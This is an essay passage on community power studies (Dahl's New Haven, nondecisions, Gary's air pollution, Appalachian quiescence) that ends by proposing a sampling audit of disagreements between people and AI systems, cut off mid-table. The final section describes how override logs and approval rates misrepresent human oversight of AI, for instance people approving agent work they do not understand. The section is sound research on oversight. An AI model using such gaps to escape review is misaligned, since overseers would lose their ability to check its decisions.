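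For business, Domhoff started with the 25 directors of the First New Haven National Bank and traced the other boards on which they and their fellow directors sat. This produced a network of 416 people, 319 of them local. Of the local people, 56 percent belonged to at least one of the three clubs. The share was 80 percent among the 91 who sat on two or more boards, and 24 of the bank's 25 directors were members. Dahl, who defined the social elite differently, had also found 24 members of it, but among all 238 Economic Notables.

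Much of the difference arises because Domhoff's social list is nearly six times as long as Dahl's. If Dahl had lengthened his list that much, and the added families had been as likely as the original ones to include an Economic Notable, his overlap would have risen from 10 percent of the Economic Notables to about 59 percent, close to Domhoff's 56. As a share of the social elite, the overlap is small and nearly the same in both studies. About 10 percent of Dahl's ball families were on his economic list, and the 179 or so local directors in Domhoff's clubs equal about 13 percent of his club families.

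The length of the social list poorly explains its overlap with the bank's directors, however, since the list covers less than 1 percent of the county's families but 96 percent of the directors of its leading bank. This is Domhoff's best evidence that the people at the center of New Haven business belonged to one social world.

He is less consistent about what counts as a large overlap. The Lawn Club and the Country Club shared 76 members, about 15 percent of one and 12 percent of the other, and Domhoff cites this to support treating the clubs as parts of a single upper class. Dahl took an overlap of 10 percent as a sign that two elites were distinct.

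Club membership has other weaknesses as an indicator. *How to Do Power Structure Research*, a guide on Domhoff's website Who Rules America?, warns of "false positives", such as elected officials given honorary membership because of their office. According to the guide, these are not a problem in reasonably large samples. But a few could matter in a group of 25 directors or 50 leaders, and because they always add to the overlap, a larger sample does not cancel them out. A man might also join a downtown club because he had become a bank director, so his membership would result from business success and would not indicate an older family position.

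Dahl complained that these clubs excluded Jews and Italians. Domhoff can answer that a list of the social elite should reflect whom the elite let in. That answer works for the social list, but not for a conclusion about everyone with economic power. A wealthy Jewish merchant could own a large downtown property and belong to none of the clubs. Dahl's property rules would include him, which would lower the overlap. Domhoff's network would miss him unless he shared a board with someone already in it. Each man's economic list therefore somewhat favors his own conclusion, because Dahl's rules include owners from outside the old circle, while Domhoff starts from a bank central to that circle and follows its ties outward.

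Domhoff's two accounts of the network also differ. In the main article, it includes 54 of the 60 firms with assets of $1 million or more. In the supplement, it includes 54 of the 69 New Haven banks and corporations listed in a national business directory for 1959. The totals may come from different definitions, but using the second lowers the coverage from 90 percent to 78 and raises the number of firms left out from six to 15. In the main article, the bank has 26 ties to seven of the nine other most central organizations. In the supplement, it has 25 ties to six of them, all banks and utilities. The supplement separately mentions two ties to a law firm that was also among the nine, and including these would make seven organizations but 27 ties. These differences don't affect the finding that the bank was the best-connected company in the city, but they make the 90 percent figure less certain.

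A tie between firms also doesn't show that they acted together. Of the 416 people in the network, 320 sat on only one board, and a single shared director was enough to include a firm. The same caution applies to Yale's links. Eleven of its trustees, officers and professors held 15 directorships in 13 local companies, which is hard to reconcile with Dahl's view that the university was isolated. But four of the eleven had retired from Yale. The university's secretary and the president's assistant, who each sat on a bank board, were in a much better position to speak for Yale than a professor of architectural engineering on the board of a quarrying company.

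### From cumulative to dispersed inequalities

Dahl used the weak overlap between social standing, wealth and office to support his larger claim that the city's inequalities had gone from cumulative to dispersed, meaning that money, votes, office, knowledge and standing had come to belong largely to different people. The industrialists had taken over only some of the old Protestant families' advantages, and those families kept their social standing and education. The politicians from immigrant families, whom Dahl called "ex-plebes", started with only their popularity among voters, which won them office and, with it, legal authority and city jobs to hand out.

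Dispersion concerns who has each resource. It says nothing about how unequally people share it, as an invented example with four residents makes clear.

| Resident | Cumulative city: money, popularity, knowledge | Dispersed city: money, popularity, knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7 | 7, 1, 1 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 7, 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 7 |
| D | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

In both cities, one person has seven-tenths of the money, one has seven-tenths of the popularity and one has seven-tenths of the knowledge. The second city is better protected against rule by A, because B and C can each oppose him with something he lacks. But D is no better off than in the first city. He may benefit if the others compete for his support, as Dahl expected politicians who needed votes to do, but dispersion alone does not guarantee this. *Power in New Haven* treats the city's riots of the late 1960s as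 a sign that many Black residents felt left out, and says that pluralist models do not usually include riots.

It is hard to tell from two elite lists whether the city of the 1950s fits the right-hand column, because they cover only the top. A proper test would measure several resources for a sample of all residents and see how closely they correlate. The measures would need to be chosen carefully. Half the families in New Haven's First Ward had incomes below $700 in 1949, which made it the poorest ward by that measure, but three-quarters of its residents were Yale students. A survey would record a dispersed inequality because the students had little money but a lot of schooling, even though many of them would presumably have had both within ten years.

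People can also use one resource to gain another. In Dahl's own account, the ex-plebes turned popularity into office, and office into jobs and influence. Money can likewise pay for lawyers, planners and publicity. The easier such exchanges are, the less it matters which resources people start with, and the less we can learn about who could prevail from who holds what at a given time.

Petras disputes the beginning of Dahl's account as well as its end. He points out that Dahl gives no figures for the early mayors' wealth, and that between 1793 and 1839 voters elected equal numbers of Federalists, the party of the old elite, and their opponents. Roger Sherman, the first elected mayor, was a farmer's son who had worked as a shoemaker, though Petras concedes that he may have been an exception. The party figures are not decisive either, since both parties could have picked their candidates from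 the same small circle, but they do suggest that early New Haven had more competition than the word "oligarchy" implies.

Petras's more interesting argument is that rich men gave up local office because it was no longer worth their while. As firms came to sell to national markets and the federal government took over more decisions, city government mattered less to these men, and they left it to people of lower status. In support, he cites Robert and Helen Lynd's studies of Muncie, Indiana, where men of modest background also took over local politics although the town had few immigrants. If he is right, the change in who held office reflects the declining value of the office, and little or no gain in popular control.

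This explanation probably accounts for part of the change, but it fits national manufacturers better than banks, utilities and downtown landowners, whose property could not leave New Haven. The Chamber of Commerce hurried to meet Lee after the 1953 election, which suggests that local business leaders still thought City Hall controlled something valuable. They may have wanted the city's help without wanting to hold office.

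Dahl distinguished New Haven's path from the nation's. He thought agrarian America had spread political resources more evenly than any earlier society, and that industry then concentrated them. In New Haven, he thought, industry broke up an existing concentration. Wrong nevertheless took the book to suggest that other cities, and American society at large, had followed the same broad course. The dispersal was not necessarily permanent, and *Model City*, in The American Prospect, notes that Dahl took a darker view in his later work.

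### Posts and benefits

Suppose one city has no notables in office, and its redevelopment program raises downtown property values by $20 million. If the notables own 60 percent of that property, they gain $12 million. In another city, notables hold six of the ten top posts and vote for a $20 million health program funded by a property tax, of which they pay 60 percent, or $12 million. Comparing officeholders with elite lists would suggest that the notables were weak in the first city and strong in the second, although they profited only in the first.

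Petras objects that the family backgrounds of the mayors in Dahl's history reveal little about which interests they served. The same objection applies to redevelopment. Lee was not born into the elite, yet his program gave the telephone company a new site and forced thousands of poorer families to move. A strong overlap between decision-makers and the elites would have been no more conclusive. Business people sat on the 1958 charter commission, but the charter they supported failed.

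Benefits are not proof of power either, because people sometimes gain from decisions they did nothing to bring about. A researcher therefore needs to record what each group wanted and did as well as what it received. Schumaker did part of this in Lawrence, Kansas, by comparing the outcomes of issues with the preferences of different kinds of residents. For New Haven, a researcher could begin with the city assessments that Dahl used to pick the Economic Notables. Tracking the same properties through the 1960s and comparing them with similar ones outside the project areas would give a rough estimate of what their owners gained. The rents that relocated families paid before and after they moved would help estimate what relocation cost them.

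## Whether influence can be seen only in open conflict

Most of the families who lost their homes to redevelopment are missing from Dahl's scores. They may have accepted the program, or they may have disliked it and seen no point in saying so. Dahl and his colleagues thought that only open disagreement let a researcher test who had power. Their critics replied that this test misses anyone whose power is so secure that nobody challenges it.

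### Why the pluralists looked for disagreement

Bachrach and Baratz argue in *Decisions and Nondecisions* that power requires a conflict of interests or values. Although they criticized Dahl, they agreed with him on this point. In their example, an armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt, and the man halts. If the man is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, he would have stopped even if the sentry had been unarmed. Without some sign that the man wanted to keep walking, an observer cannot tell power from agreement. Similarly, when a caseworker signs an AI system's recommendation without comment, an observer cannot tell whether the caseworker agreed with it or yielded to it.

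Any claim that A has power over B implies that B would have acted differently without A. Lukes points out that open conflict provides evidence of this. If B has publicly asked for a park on a site and A gets a parking garage built there instead, the researcher already knows what B wanted. The researcher must look for that evidence elsewhere when B has said nothing. Polsby therefore compared direct conflict to an experimental test of people's ability to affect outcomes.

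Dahl's scoring rule departed from this requirement by counting unopposed proposals as successes. Lukes thinks the rule contradicts Dahl's stated method but is better than the method, because it counts influence exercised without open conflict. However, the rule credits only the person who made the proposal, not someone who discouraged others from opposing it or kept a rival proposal from coming up.

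### How a grievance fails to become an issue

Bachrach and Baratz argued in 1962 that power has two "faces". People use it to win disputes and to confine public debate to matters that do not threaten them. *Decisions and Nondecisions* defines nondecision-making as what happens when a community's dominant values, accepted rules, power relations and means of force prevent a grievance from growing into an issue that calls for a decision. A council that debates and rejects a request has made an ordinary decision, and so has one that votes to do nothing. Bachrach and Baratz borrowed the phrase "mobilization of bias" from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who held that every form of organization makes some conflicts easy to raise and others hard.

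Their example comes from *Small Town in Mass Society*, Vidich and Bensman's study of a town they called Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept them quiet, so nobody had to vote them down. They knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled its business by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professional people like themselves. Bachrach and Baratz concluded that although a nondecision is invisible, a researcher can observe both the grievance and the obstacles to raising it.

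Anticipated reactions kept the school administrators quiet, but Wolfinger found a case in the same book where such reactions made officials responsive. When supporters of a measure in Springdale gathered enough backing through a community club, the village board gave in to keep them from running their own candidates against its members. A researcher who finds people adjusting to what others might do still has to establish who is adjusting to whom.

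Bachrach and Baratz later weakened their idea by broadening it. *Power and Poverty* (1970) defines a nondecision as any decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests, at any stage from before people voice a demand to after officials have agreed to it. Wolfinger objected that a decision-maker would then commit a nondecision every time he won. In Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz counted the leading business association's support for racial integration as a nondecision because they thought it kept middle-class and militant Black residents divided. If both helping and resisting a reform can count as suppressing it, no evidence could show that a group had not suppressed it.

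*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) identifies another confusion, between covert control by particular people and a general bias in how a community works. A mayor who hides a petition in a drawer exercises covert control, and a researcher needs evidence of what he did. The bias is general if, for example, a council hears petitions only on weekday mornings, when most tenants are at work. The researcher then needs evidence of the schedule's effect, which may be unintended. The narrower 1963 definition is easier to apply, as long as the researcher keeps these two kinds of case apart.

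### Dirty air in Gary

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the political scientist Matthew Crenson tried to explain the absence of an issue. According to Lukes, Crenson first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the makeup of the population could fully explain why some American cities acted on dirty air much later than others. He then compared East Chicago and Gary, neighboring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to control pollution in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

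U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson argued that for years nobody in Gary raised the issue of air pollution because people expected the company to object. The company's reputation later helped to block attempts to pass a law, and it influenced the contents of the one that finally passed. U.S. Steel had this influence while hardly entering local politics. One campaigner recalled that its executives would nod sympathetically, agree that pollution was terrible and do nothing either way. He thought an open fight might have achieved something. A count like Dahl's would have recorded few vetoes by the company, or none.

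Gary also had a strong party organization, which East Chicago lacked when it acted on pollution. Party leaders had little to gain from clean air, because it benefits everyone a little and gives them no favors to hand out. To separate the effects of party and industry, Crenson analyzed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Strong parties generally made it less likely too, but they made it more likely where industry was reputed to be powerful, apparently because party leaders could use the issue to bargain with industry. By that pattern, Gary's party should have made pollution more likely to become an issue, so U.S. Steel must account for more of the delay than the comparison of the two cities suggests.

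Dahl's circle had criticized Hunter for treating a reputation for power as proof of power. Crenson instead treated reputation as a cause, since officials who believe that a company will punish them may hold back whether or not they are right. *Decisions and Nondecisions* has a footnote on "misanticipated reactions", in which someone grudgingly does what he thinks another person wants and later finds that he was wrong. If U.S. Steel would have accepted a law in 1950, the officials were mistaken about the company, but their fear of it still explains the delay. The company could also have corrected the mistake by saying that it would accept a law.

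Lukes thinks Crenson had good grounds for assuming that residents would rather not be poisoned, as long as they could have clean air without losing their jobs. That condition matters in a city with one dominant employer, where some residents may have accepted the smoke to keep their wages. Although East Chicago was also a steel city and still acted against smoke, it had several employers and would have suffered less if one of them had cut back. Crenson has strong evidence that U.S. Steel's position affected Gary's politics, but it is harder to say how many residents would have demanded a law if they had not feared for their jobs.

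Dahl's formula can also fail when two causes are each enough to produce a result, a possibility Lukes notes. Suppose a clean-air proposal has no chance of reaching a city's council if either the steel company or the party discourages it, and an 80 percent chance if neither does. When both discourage it, removing either one alone leaves the chance at zero. M is therefore zero for each, although together they lower the chance by 0.8. A researcher who considers them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither had any power over the issue.

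### Quiet in a coal valley

In *Power and Powerlessness* (1982, first published in 1980), John Gaventa studied the Clear Fork Valley, a poor mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee where outside companies controlled the land and its minerals. He had expected such glaring inequality to cause an upheaval, and wanted to know why he found so little protest. As he later summarized in *Beyond the Prepositions* (2020), the local elites had, over time, won decisions about resources, used their position to keep other issues off the agenda, and instilled a sense of powerlessness that led people to accept the situation.

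The valley's history helps rule out contentment as the explanation for people's silence. Gaventa's book includes a chapter on a wave of union protest between 1929 and 1933, which its opponents put down. People who have rebelled and lost may still want what they fought for but stay quiet because of what they expect to happen if they speak. An observer who arrives a generation later may mistake their silence for a local tradition.

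Residents did challenge the companies once they had better information and organization. In a follow-up paper, *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2018) describes two community groups that grew out of activists' research into who owned the land. The groups fought destructive mining and unequal taxes, and eventually spread across Tennessee and Kentucky. One would expect this if people had kept quiet partly because they saw no way to win.

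However, the anthropologist James Scott argued that Gaventa had underestimated how much resistance was already going on, perhaps out of sight of researchers and elites. Gaventa has since acknowledged dozens of examples of organizing that he missed at the time or that began later. Organizing that began later supports his explanation of the earlier quiet, but organizing that he missed means the valley was never as quiet as he thought. Election results would not have settled how much resistance there was. In 2016 about 80 percent of voters in the valley's four counties chose Donald Trump, and that result did not reveal that local groups were campaigning against corporate control of land.

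### Power over what people want

Gaventa's idea that people can come to accept their own powerlessness came from Lukes, who supervised his research. In *Power*, first published in 1974, Lukes called Dahl's approach one-dimensional because it looked only at open disputes. He called Bachrach and Baratz's approach two-dimensional because it added grievances that people had but could not get onto the agenda. Lukes objected that when Bachrach and Baratz found no grievance, they assumed that people agreed with the way things were, and suggested that only a philosopher could say whether the agreement was genuine. He proposed a third dimension, in which the powerful keep grievances from forming by shaping what people know and want. He still defended this view in the 2005 edition.

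He found support for it in *Who Governs?*, where Dahl wrote that ordinary people in early New Haven shared the old elite's belief in its right to govern. Dahl also wrote that modern leaders shape citizens' preferences as well as respond to them, and that schools had indoctrinated nearly every adult to some degree. Dahl saw that preferences have causes, but he took preferences as given in his tally.

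The danger is that a researcher may overrule what people say they want. Polsby warned that an analyst who assigns "real" interests to a social class can dismiss any disagreement from its members as false consciousness, so no behavior could prove the analyst wrong. Dahl had made the same complaint about theories of hidden rulers. Lukes answers that people's real interests are what they would choose if they were free of the power in question. The researcher must give grounds for thinking they would have chosen differently and identify how someone prevented them from doing so.

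How people act when control weakens is one source of evidence. Lukes mentions how Czechs reacted when their government relaxed its controls in 1968. He also discusses the Indian caste system, which outsiders often took for a hierarchy that everyone accepted. Lower castes often tried to rise by adopting Brahmin customs, although this was forbidden in theory. That is weak evidence against acceptance, because people can want a better place in a hierarchy without rejecting it. Mass conversions of Untouchables to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism are better evidence, since those religions offered an escape from caste, but they are less informative about the people who did not convert.

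People may also stay silent for reasons other than someone having shaped their wants. In the 2005 edition, Lukes reproduces the sociologist Charles Tilly's list of reasons why people submit to domination. They may resist covertly, get enough in return to put up with it, or expect to lose too much by rebelling. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that workers accept capitalism because they can improve their lives under it, and that no ideology can deceive people on a mass scale for long. Fear of losing one's job could explain the silence in Gary, and the memory of defeat could explain much of the silence in the Clear Fork Valley. A researcher should rule out such reasons before concluding that power has shaped what people want.

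### The case against studying what did not happen

Polsby's best-known reply was that for every event there are infinitely many things that did not happen. A city might have built free housing, abolished its police or moved its harbor, and an observer who picks the significant omissions is likely to pick those that suit his theory. Polsby was willing to include outcomes that many residents wanted and did not get, and he thought the New Haven method had a reasonable chance of finding these insofar as people explicitly pursued them. But the critics were mainly interested in people who wanted something and did not pursue it. Polsby's standard for choosing omissions is sound, but tracing open decisions is a poor way to find the ones that meet it.

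Wolfinger raised a harder problem in 1971. Suppose a theory predicts that displaced tenants would demand new housing if nobody held them back, and they make no demand. Either someone used power to stop them or the theory was wrong about what they would do, and we can't tell which from their silence. He also cited the economist Mancur Olson, who had shown that people can rationally stay out of a campaign they want to succeed, because each person's effort makes so little difference. So the tenants might all want new housing but each leave the campaigning to the others.

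Wolfinger added that nobody had yet done field research explicitly on nondecisions, and that Bachrach and Baratz had surveyed Baltimore's residents but barely used the results. Crenson's book, published the same year, partly answers him. People in East Chicago had the same reasons as people in Gary to leave campaigning to others, yet their city acted on pollution 13 years earlier. This makes it less likely that the theory was simply wrong about what residents of a polluted steel city would want.

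The political scientist Frederick Frey replied in the same journal with *Comment* (1971). He said he wanted to rescue the question of "nonissues" from the quarrel between elitists and pluralists, not to write another attack in it. Lukes quotes his joke that with a little more effort, scholars could make a difficult problem "seem impossible". In his *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"* (1971), Wolfinger found that they agreed on a good deal. Both considered Bachrach and Baratz's research procedures unsatisfactory, and neither thought the idea of nondecisions discredited *Who Governs?* Wolfinger also knew of no researcher who denied that studying only overt conflict would miss many exercises of power. By then they disagreed mostly about whether anyone could get adequate evidence.

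Returning to the debate in 2021, Baldwin complained that critics had fixed on one of Dahl's six measures of influence. It is unfair to suggest that Dahl could see influence only in open conflict, given how much he wrote about elections and the caution of politicians. But he did not score those observations, so they could not change the ranking of leaders.

### Silence and caution in New Haven

Dahl wrote that a political issue hardly exists until it gets the attention of a significant part of the "political stratum", his term for the minority of citizens who are active in politics. He also thought that any dissatisfied group in New Haven could almost certainly find a spokesman within this stratum. Lukes objects that Dahl reached this conclusion by studying only groups that had won a hearing, and none that had tried and failed.

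The residents of Oak Street could have demanded new homes nearby before the demolition began, places in the new apartments at rents they could afford, or repairs to the sound buildings. Shopkeepers who rented their premises could have asked for compensation for lost customers. Black residents across the city could have demanded that anyone receiving cleared land first agree to rent and sell to people of any race. None of these demands appears among Dahl's eight redevelopment decisions. But some residents may have raised them with a landlord, a priest or the relocation office, where a researcher who started from the main decisions would not have found them.

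The dispute over Lebov's metal houses suggests one reason for such a gap. The white homeowners knew who they were and what they stood to lose, so they could organize. The poor families who might have lived in the houses did not yet know which of them would get a place. They would have found it hard to organize even if nobody had tried to stop them.

Dahl thought that all the major groups in New Haven shared a set of beliefs. Stone and Whelan reply that the deep racial divide that became evident in American cities in the 1960s contradicts this. The riots in New Haven fit their view, but they are imperfect evidence about 1957, because another ten years of demolition and the civil rights movement could have created new grievances. Interviews with Oak Street families before they moved would have been much better evidence, but the 1959 voter survey came too late to reach them by then.

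Dahl's main answer to the problem of silent citizens was that voters indirectly influence elected leaders. Wolfinger stressed that he had seen evidence of this, having watched Lee and his aides worry constantly about elections. But Lukes points out that an elite can have the same kind of indirect influence. A mayor who avoids proposals that voters would punish may also avoid those that bankers would refuse to finance.

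Bachrach and Baratz argued that the Citizens Action Commission's failure to object to Lee's plans might mean that it was weak, or that it and the interests behind it were so powerful that Lee never proposed anything they would oppose. Wolfinger answered that the commission's silence was only one piece of Dahl's evidence, and that by the early 1960s it had a reputation for being under the mayor's control. This is a fair point about the commission, but Dahl himself recognized that Lee took care to propose what its members would accept.

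Dahl had better evidence of Lee's caution about voters than of his caution about investors, because Wolfinger worked in City Hall and not in a bank. But if Lee's caution about voters counts as their indirect influence, his caution about investors must count as indirect influence too. The most useful cases would be those where the two groups wanted different things. For example, if Lee had considered a popular tax on downtown property to pay for rehousing, dropping it after talking to bankers would be evidence of their influence, and keeping it despite their objections would be evidence that voters mattered more to him.

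### Signs a researcher can look for

Withdrawn proposals, such as Logue's idea of rebuilding downtown in small parts, are the easiest to find, because they often survive in drafts or in staff members' memories. The reason for the withdrawal matters too, since a plan that the staff dropped because engineers found the ground too soft is no evidence of anyone's power. Officials may prefer to give technical reasons for political decisions, so a note written before the withdrawal is more reliable than an explanation given afterward.

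Complaints that got no hearing take longer to collect. They may survive in letters to the mayor, legal aid files, church records or the notes of relocation officers. The researcher should record what each person asked for, who received the request and what happened next, and do the same for similar requests from better-placed people. If the council heard 6 of 10 requests from property owners and 2 of 40 from tenants, the researcher should find out why. The council may have favored the owners, or the tenants may have asked for things that only the state could provide.

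Comparing a city with similar places helps researchers decide which missing issues are worth explaining. Wolfinger notes that McFarland had suggested this method for identifying significant nonevents. It partly avoids Polsby's objection, because the list of missing issues comes from what people elsewhere demanded and not from the researcher's own idea of justice. A researcher studying New Haven could look for cities that cleared similar neighborhoods and whose residents openly demanded rehousing. The researcher would then check whether those cities had more tenants' groups, a different federal office or less dependence on a few large investors.

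Behavior after a threat ends can reveal even more. In a hypothetical example, one landlord owns most of a neighborhood, and tenants there send the city 3 complaints a year per 1,000 households. In a similar neighborhood with many landlords, the rate is 12. The large landlord then sells to dozens of smaller owners, and the first neighborhood's rate rises to 10 while the other's rises to 13. The gap has shrunk from 9 to 3, which suggests that fear of the landlord had been holding back about 6 complaints per 1,000 households. Complaints might also have risen because the new owners neglected the buildings, so the researcher should check whether the problems existed before the sale.

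Sometimes people openly raise a long-suppressed issue while the threat that kept it quiet remains. Bachrach and Baratz expected defenders of the existing order to respond by openly and deliberately using the methods that had previously worked without effort. They were thinking of the demands Black Southerners were making in the early 1960s. If employers start firing people who sign a petition, the researcher learns what earlier signers might have feared. But an employer who punishes people today did not necessarily threaten them ten years ago, so the researcher still needs testimony or records from before the open conflict.

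## Sampling disagreements between people and AI systems

Silence is as hard to interpret in an office that uses an AI system as it was on Oak Street. But computers record much of what happens in a hospital, benefits office, bank or software firm, which gives an auditor there an advantage over Dahl's team. The difficulty is volume, since such an institution may make 100,000 decisions a year with an AI system's help.

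Dahl's team asked participants which decisions mattered most. This works for a few large projects, but people who handle hundreds of similar files will mostly remember the unusual ones, so the auditor also needs a random sample. The procedure proposed below combines the two approaches. Several of its steps are well established, but it has not been tested as a whole.

1. Define what counts as one decision. Dahl's team had to do this, and so does anyone who studies responses to AI advice.
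2. List every decision in which an AI system advised or acted. This is ordinary survey practice.
3. Group the decisions by stakes, subject and degree of automation. Grouping is also standard in surveys, and the subjects correspond to Dahl's issue-areas.
4. Draw cases at random within each group, as survey researchers do.
5. Add the decisions that affected people call most important. This adapts Dahl's selection rule, which relied on people who had taken part.
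6. Include cases with no recorded disagreement. This is an adaptation too, and it responds to the critics who said that Dahl looked only at open conflict.

### Defining and listing the decisions

The amount of disagreement an auditor finds can depend on whether they count single actions or plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts for single actions but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. Pooling the two would hide the disagreement over plans, because one plan can lead to dozens of prompts.

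A sensible unit to sample is the smallest choice that affects someone outside the process, such as a claim granted, a treatment given or a change added to a program. Individual commands are then recorded as steps toward that choice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a smaller unit. It drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message. The company acknowledges that this overrepresents work that takes many calls. It had to sample calls because it could not reliably link its customers' separate requests into sessions, but an institution auditing its own files can usually make those links.

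Even a good administrative database may not record the decision itself. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied an algorithm at the Swedish Public Employment Service that recommended whether a jobseeker should search alone or join a support program. The database recorded the recommendation but had no single field for the caseworker's decision, so Rambjer inferred it largely from whether the jobseeker started a program within three months. Some entries were routine updates that involved no decision, so Rambjer removed identical repeat entries made less than a month apart, about 4 percent of the total.

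The list should include decisions that the AI system carried out alone and cases in which it gave no advice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German program in which the software labeled scans as normal or suspicious if it could do so with confidence, and made no prediction for the others. Those other scans should be a separate group, because radiologists had no prediction to disagree with, and counting the scans as agreements would make disagreement look rarer than it was.

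### Why overrides alone mislead

Searching the log for overrides is the quickest way to find disagreements, but it misses people who disagreed at first and then accepted the AI system's recommendation. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* recorded clinicians' diagnoses of ear images before and after they saw an AI system's recommendation. In 499 of 1,300 assessments, the first diagnosis differed from the recommendation. The clinicians then accepted the recommendation in 395 of these and rejected it in 104.

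An ordinary clinic doesn't record a doctor's initial opinion. Its override log would contain the 104 rejections and none of the 395 acceptances, so the clinician would appear to prevail every time, although the AI system had prevailed in four out of five disagreements. The log would also be a poor sample of the clinicians' judgment, because their final diagnosis was correct in only 33 of the 104 rejections but in 379 of the 395 acceptances. In another 33 cases, the clinician began with the same correct diagnosis as the AI system and ended with a wrong one, so the log would show a disagreement that had not existed at the start. The study used images, and doctors treating patients may give way more or less often, but the log would still omit the cases in which they did.

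Overrides are also a biased sample of the AI system's mistakes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Approval doesn't reliably indicate agreement either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed software developers and found that those who considered monitoring more demanding were more likely to report approving code they did not fully understand.

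The auditor therefore needs some cases with no logged objection. A colleague can decide these cases again without seeing the AI system's output, or the auditor can ask the person who signed the file what they would have decided without it. Such independent review is feasible in a busy service. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a study of a tool called AI Consult in which a panel of six Kenyan family physicians graded the clinicians' notes.

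### Grouping the cases

To group cases by stakes, the auditor can ask how much an outcome changes what people have, which is Polsby's question, and how hard it would be to undo. Of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled, 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that rate, a simple random sample of 1,000 calls would contain about eight irreversible ones, too few to learn much about the actions that matter most.

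The degree of automation ranges from systems that only advise, to systems that act unless somebody stops them, to systems that act alone. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be proportionate to their risks and autonomy. The auditor should also note how hard it is to reject a recommendation. Swedish caseworkers could depart freely from most recommendations, but they needed a committee's approval to place someone in job search assistance when the algorithm had recommended something else. If few did so, the need for approval may have deterred them.

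Within a subject, it can help to separate extreme scores from middling ones. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to very high or low ones. When they departed from a score, they explained that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history, an explanation an override log would normally leave out.

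After the random draw, the auditor adds the cases that claimants, patients or customers consider most important, found through complaints, appeals and the groups that represent them. The auditor must leave these cases out of the percentages, because people will mostly nominate decisions that went badly. The added cases can reveal disputes that the grouping missed, such as those of claimants who gave up before a person saw their file.

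### What field records show

The figures in the records of 2025 and 2026 vary widely, partly because they count different things. In medicine, *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning* examined real cases of bloodstream infection in which doctors received advice from a program called OneChoice. The doctors' choices matched the advice in 79 of 90 cases, or 88 percent. Treatment changed in 62 of them, so the high rate of agreement does not mean that the program usually confirmed existing treatment. These two figures also do not separate changes prompted by the program from changes the doctor would have made anyway.

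Individuals also differ in how often they accept an AI system's suggestions. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, a proof of concept rather than a record of routine care, three radiologists accepted 59 percent of the suggestions for their reports overall, but one accepted 41 percent and another 68 percent. A sample drawn mostly from one radiologist's reports would represent the department poorly.

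The Swedish data are the largest set from public administration. The 892 caseworkers made 130,705 decisions in 2022 and departed from the algorithm's recommendation in about 17,000 of them (13 percent). They had to give a reason only when they rejected a recommendation of job search assistance, and Rambjer found 3,161 recorded reasons. An auditor who looked only at cases with a recorded reason would miss at least four-fifths of the departures.

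Judges appear more willing to disagree. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on the scores that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear. In the first randomized field trial, judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time. Judges would have reached many of the same decisions without the recommendations, so this figure doesn't show how often the algorithm's position prevailed in a disagreement. Researchers also struggle to establish who was right, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. An audit of who prevailed avoids that problem because it needs only the two positions and the final decision.

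In Virginia, the effect of such recommendations on sentencing decreased over time. Anthropic found a more complicated pattern among users of Claude Code. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among those who had used it for 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had apparently moved from checking each action to intervening when something looked wrong. A researcher who counted only approvals would conclude that experienced users were supervising the agent less.

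Not every interruption is a disagreement. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32 percent supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent came because the user already had enough help. Claude classified the reasons, so a person should check some of the labels before an auditor relies on them.

The approval figures may soon cover a smaller share of the work. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have by default sent actions to an automated check instead of asking the user to approve them. When that check blocks an action, the disagreement is between two programs and involves no person. The audit should list these cases separately from disputes with people.

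### How many cases to screen

Suppose the auditor wants to estimate the share of disagreements in which the person prevailed. The standard formula for the number of disagreements needed is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, p is the expected share, and e is the margin of error. An auditor who can't estimate the share uses 0.5, which gives the largest sample size, n. For a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or 384.2, so the auditor needs 385 disagreements. If people contest 4 percent of decisions, the auditor would have to screen 385 / 0.04, or about 9,600 decisions, to find that many.

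If the log marks disagreements reliably, this screening is a database search that takes seconds. It takes much longer if someone has to open each file to learn whether the person and the AI system favored different outcomes.

Sampling by group reduces the work because the auditor can sample more cases from groups where disputes are common. At the rejection rates for Claude Code, an auditor would need to check about 12,800 prompts to find 385 rejected ones, but fewer than 1,000 plans to find 385 rejected plans. The next table applies sampling by group to an invented benefits office where people contest 4 percent of decisions overall.

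| Group | Decisions a year | Contested | Contested decisions | Screened | Disagreements found |
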